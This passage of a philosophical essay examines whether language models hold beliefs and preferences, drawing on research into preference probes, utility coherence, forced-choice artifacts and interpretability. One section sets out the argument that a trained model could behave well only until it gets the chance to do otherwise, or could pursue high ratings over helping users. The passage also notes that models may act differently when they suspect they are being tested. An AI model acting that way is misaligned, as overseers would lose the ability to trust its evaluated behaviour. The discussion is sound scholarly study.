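- **The network** is the trained system that produces every conversation. It is disposed to call itself Gemini after some prompts and Qwen after others, so it has no settled belief about its name, though it may have one about the capital of France.
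- **The conversation** is the network running on one particular text. It can call itself Qwen consistently from beginning to end.
- **The character** is whoever the text portrays. The secret agent believes that there was a breach, but so might an agent in a novel, and nobody thinks the novel's paper and ink believe it.

An interpretivist can attribute beliefs to the character a model portrays in one conversation or to the model across many prompts, depending on which gives better predictions for the purpose. To predict the next answer, we should usually consider the conversation and the character. But we need beliefs that stay the same when the prompt changes if we want to predict what a company's chatbot will tell a million strangers. This approach is sensible, but it means that "the model believes it" is often incomplete until we specify the prompts.

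Evidence from inside models suggests that the characters a model plays share some machinery without sharing their preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had the open model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict how much it favoured each task. They then told the model to play an evil character. That character's preferences correlated at −0.146 with the usual assistant's, so a probe that had learned only what the assistant likes should have done slightly worse than chance. The actual probe predicted the evil character's preferences with a correlation of +0.243.

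The direction the probe found in the model's activations also affected choices. When Gilg and colleagues pushed one task's activations along this direction and the other's the opposite way, the assistant's chance of choosing the first task could go from about 1 per cent to about 99. The same intervention worked on the other characters. They found no clear sign that the characters shared an underlying set of preferences, as they might if a single hidden agent were playing them all.

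### Do models have coherent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether a model's choices fit together. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked repeatedly, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a score to each outcome so that

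*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is the variance of that score, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. If *x* scores 1 on average, *y* scores 0 and each score has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. A model has a *preference cycle* if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The chance of finding one fell below 1 per cent in the largest models. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire, and the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing, such as GPT-4o's willingness, by these calculations, to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

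Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice had produced this last result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a scale with a neutral midpoint, and it chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed the midpoint, it ranked the countries again. In other tests on five models, reversing the order of the possible answers or asking for a number instead of words often moved the answers by more than the typical difference between human respondents in different countries.

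GPT-4o's forced choices are still part of how it behaves. Like Lichtenstein and Slovic's student, whose preference depended on the question, GPT-4o ranks lives only when it can't stay neutral. But "it values Japanese lives more" describes this behavior poorly, because that description would predict the wrong answer whenever the model can stay neutral.

Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, had nine open models generate preferences about flights, restaurants and products. The choice of model affected the results more than the wording of the prompt did, and each model's most likely answers stabilized quickly when the researchers repeated the question.

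Inconsistent choices may also be more orderly than they look. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models to choose between every pair of items in lists of 50, using four wordings and presenting each pair in both orders. One task was to decide whom a runaway car should hit. GPT-OSS 20B chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

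Chawla and colleagues used a stricter test than looking for cycles. If a model's choices follow one ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 80 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent, it should pick A over C at least 80 per cent of the time. All the models broke this rule significantly often, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

Their explanation is that a model may switch between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B equally often. It will prefer A to B two times in three, B to C two times in three, and C to A two times in three. Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one. Predicting DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices on the car dilemmas took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, while Gemma 4 31B's took only one. But predicting Gemma's judgments of which jokes were funnier took about three,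 so a model's choices can fit a single ranking on one subject and not on another.

These rankings would be desires in a fuller sense if they affected what models did outside the questionnaire. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this on seven models. The rankings they fitted predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices between outcomes. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. If the entry won, a sponsor would fund either an outcome the model had ranked high or one it had ranked low. Other models judged the entries without knowing which kind of outcome each would fund.

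| Difference between the two prompts | How often the judges preferred the first entry |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome or a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to try hard or no such instruction | 76.8% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

The effort instruction shows that the models could do better work, and the harmful outcomes show that a sponsor's plans could affect how well they worked. But the models' own rankings made no detectable difference to their work. Perhaps they didn't believe in the sponsor, or their training had taught them to do about the same work whatever the prize. Either way, a ranking that predicts only other rankings has little of the power that Lederman and Mahowald require of a good explanation.

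*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment when researchers asked them directly than when they made choices in strategic games. A model may also behave differently when it suspects it is being tested.

### Look inside or watch what it does?

If a model's answers to questions are unreliable evidence of its attitudes, researchers could try to read those attitudes from its network instead. The philosopher David Chalmers calls this *propositional interpretability*. DeVita (2026), in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, quotes his reason for wanting it. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active in a model doesn't reveal whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even finding the whole proposition doesn't reveal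 the model's attitude to it, since the model might have it as a goal, believe it or suppose it for the sake of argument.

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) doubt that probes alone can make these distinctions. One early truth probe, trained on positive statements, failed on negative ones. Later probes overcame much of this problem, but a probe that separates true statements from false ones may be detecting what experts widely believe rather than truth.

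Friedman and Duede worry mainly about *acceptance*. A barrister can accept that a client is innocent and plan the whole defence around that claim without believing it. In the barrister's mind, the accepted claim may guide reasoning and fit with other claims much as a belief would. We can tell the two apart by changing the evidence and the stakes. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change, while an acceptance may disappear when the trial ends. Friedman and Duede therefore want researchers to study models' behaviour across many realistic contexts first, and to use tools that examine the models' internals alongside these tests.

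Gilg and colleagues measured choices first, then looked inside the model for something that predicted and affected them. This order suits interpretivism, because interpretivists need to know what pattern there is before asking what produces it. But looking inside can still correct an interpretation based on behavior, as a brain scan could with Ruth.

### Are goals only patterns?

Some researchers have argued that training could give a model almost any inner goal, and that many of these goals would lead it to behave well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that this treats a goal as a thing inside the model, separate from its behaviour. They think goals are only patterns in behaviour. If so, training a model to behave well doesn't leave its goal to chance.

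The reply is that a capable planner also needs a standard for comparing possible plans if it is to deal with situations it has never met. Two models that behaved identically in training might use different standards. One might look for plans that help the user, and the other for plans that get high ratings. They would choose different plans when a bad plan was likely to get a high rating.

Dennett's view can accommodate this reply. On his view, a model's goal, like Ruth's wish, is a pattern that includes what the model would do in situations that haven't come up. So even if Belrose and Pope are right that there is no goal slot, good behaviour in training still leaves the goal uncertain, because it shows only part of the pattern.

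There is also some evidence of inner states that guide planning. Friedman and Duede describe experiments that traced the features a model used to end a couplet on the right rhyme. The philosopher Iwan Williams argues that such features have some but not all of the marks of an intention. Planning a rhyme is much simpler than planning a career, but this sort of evidence could show which standard a planner uses.

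### Does interpretivism attribute too much?

We could explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by its wish to clean the flat, but DeVita denies that this describes anything real. He thinks the same of explanations that give a language model knowledge and desires. Words like "believe" suggest that the machine has the psychology of a living thing.

Interpretivists can account for the vacuum cleaner. If attributing a wish to it adds little to a description of its program, it has at most a desire in a very minimal sense, like Dennett's thermostat. Someone who says that a language model's beliefs aren't real because it has no brain is assuming that beliefs require a brain, which interpretivists deny.

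Other philosophers still explain behaviour in this way but use a modified term in place of "belief". Chalmers says a system has *quasi-beliefs* if we can interpret its behaviour as showing beliefs, and leaves open whether these are genuine beliefs. Schwitzgebel's term "belief*" would fit a model that says Lu reads French, draws the right conclusions from this and acts on them, but feels no surprise on learning that Lu doesn't.

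DeVita finds quasi-beliefs hollow and proposes purely informational states instead. In his version of desire, a system takes a query, finds relevant information, ranks possible outputs relative to some goal and produces the best one. This doesn't avoid the problem, because it relies on "goal", one of the words we were trying to explain.

Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deflating Deflationism* that models' failures at easy tasks, which some people take to show that models have no minds, may have another cause. Models have had trouble counting the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than poor arithmetic. People also make predictable errors without lacking minds. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many give a number, forgetting that it was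 Noah. Grzankowski and colleagues think we may attribute beliefs and desires to models unless we find a reason not to, but should be much more careful about attributing consciousness.

### How Ruth's case differs

Anne fills the gaps in what she knows about her mother from what she knows about herself and other people. People share a design, so they get hungry, grow attached to places and dislike losing arguments. Smith and colleagues point out that even with animals, we can usually guess the drives and work out the beliefs from them. With a language model, we may have to guess both at once. The model's fluent English makes this harder to notice, because it learned to write from people who did have our drives. We would expect a person who said they badly wanted a charity to get the money to work harder on the essay that could win it, but the same inference failed for language models in Zhou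 and Ackerman's experiment.

Ruth is also a single continuing agent. If she tells the buyer on Monday that she won't sell, she remembers it on Tuesday, and her children can hold her to it. A network can run in thousands of conversations at once, and unless somebody has added a memory, what it says in one has no effect on the others. Sixty years of living with her own decisions may have made Ruth's preferences more consistent, but a network has little comparable experience to do this. A language agent that keeps a record of its promises and consults it is more like Ruth in this respect.

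Researchers can collect more conversations from a language model in a day than Ruth will have in her life, and they can repeat a conversation with one word changed. This makes it easier to test whether a model believes that Lu reads French or is trying to repair a program. But many short conversations don't add up to one long life, and only a system that lasts a long time can spend sixty years wanting to keep a farm.
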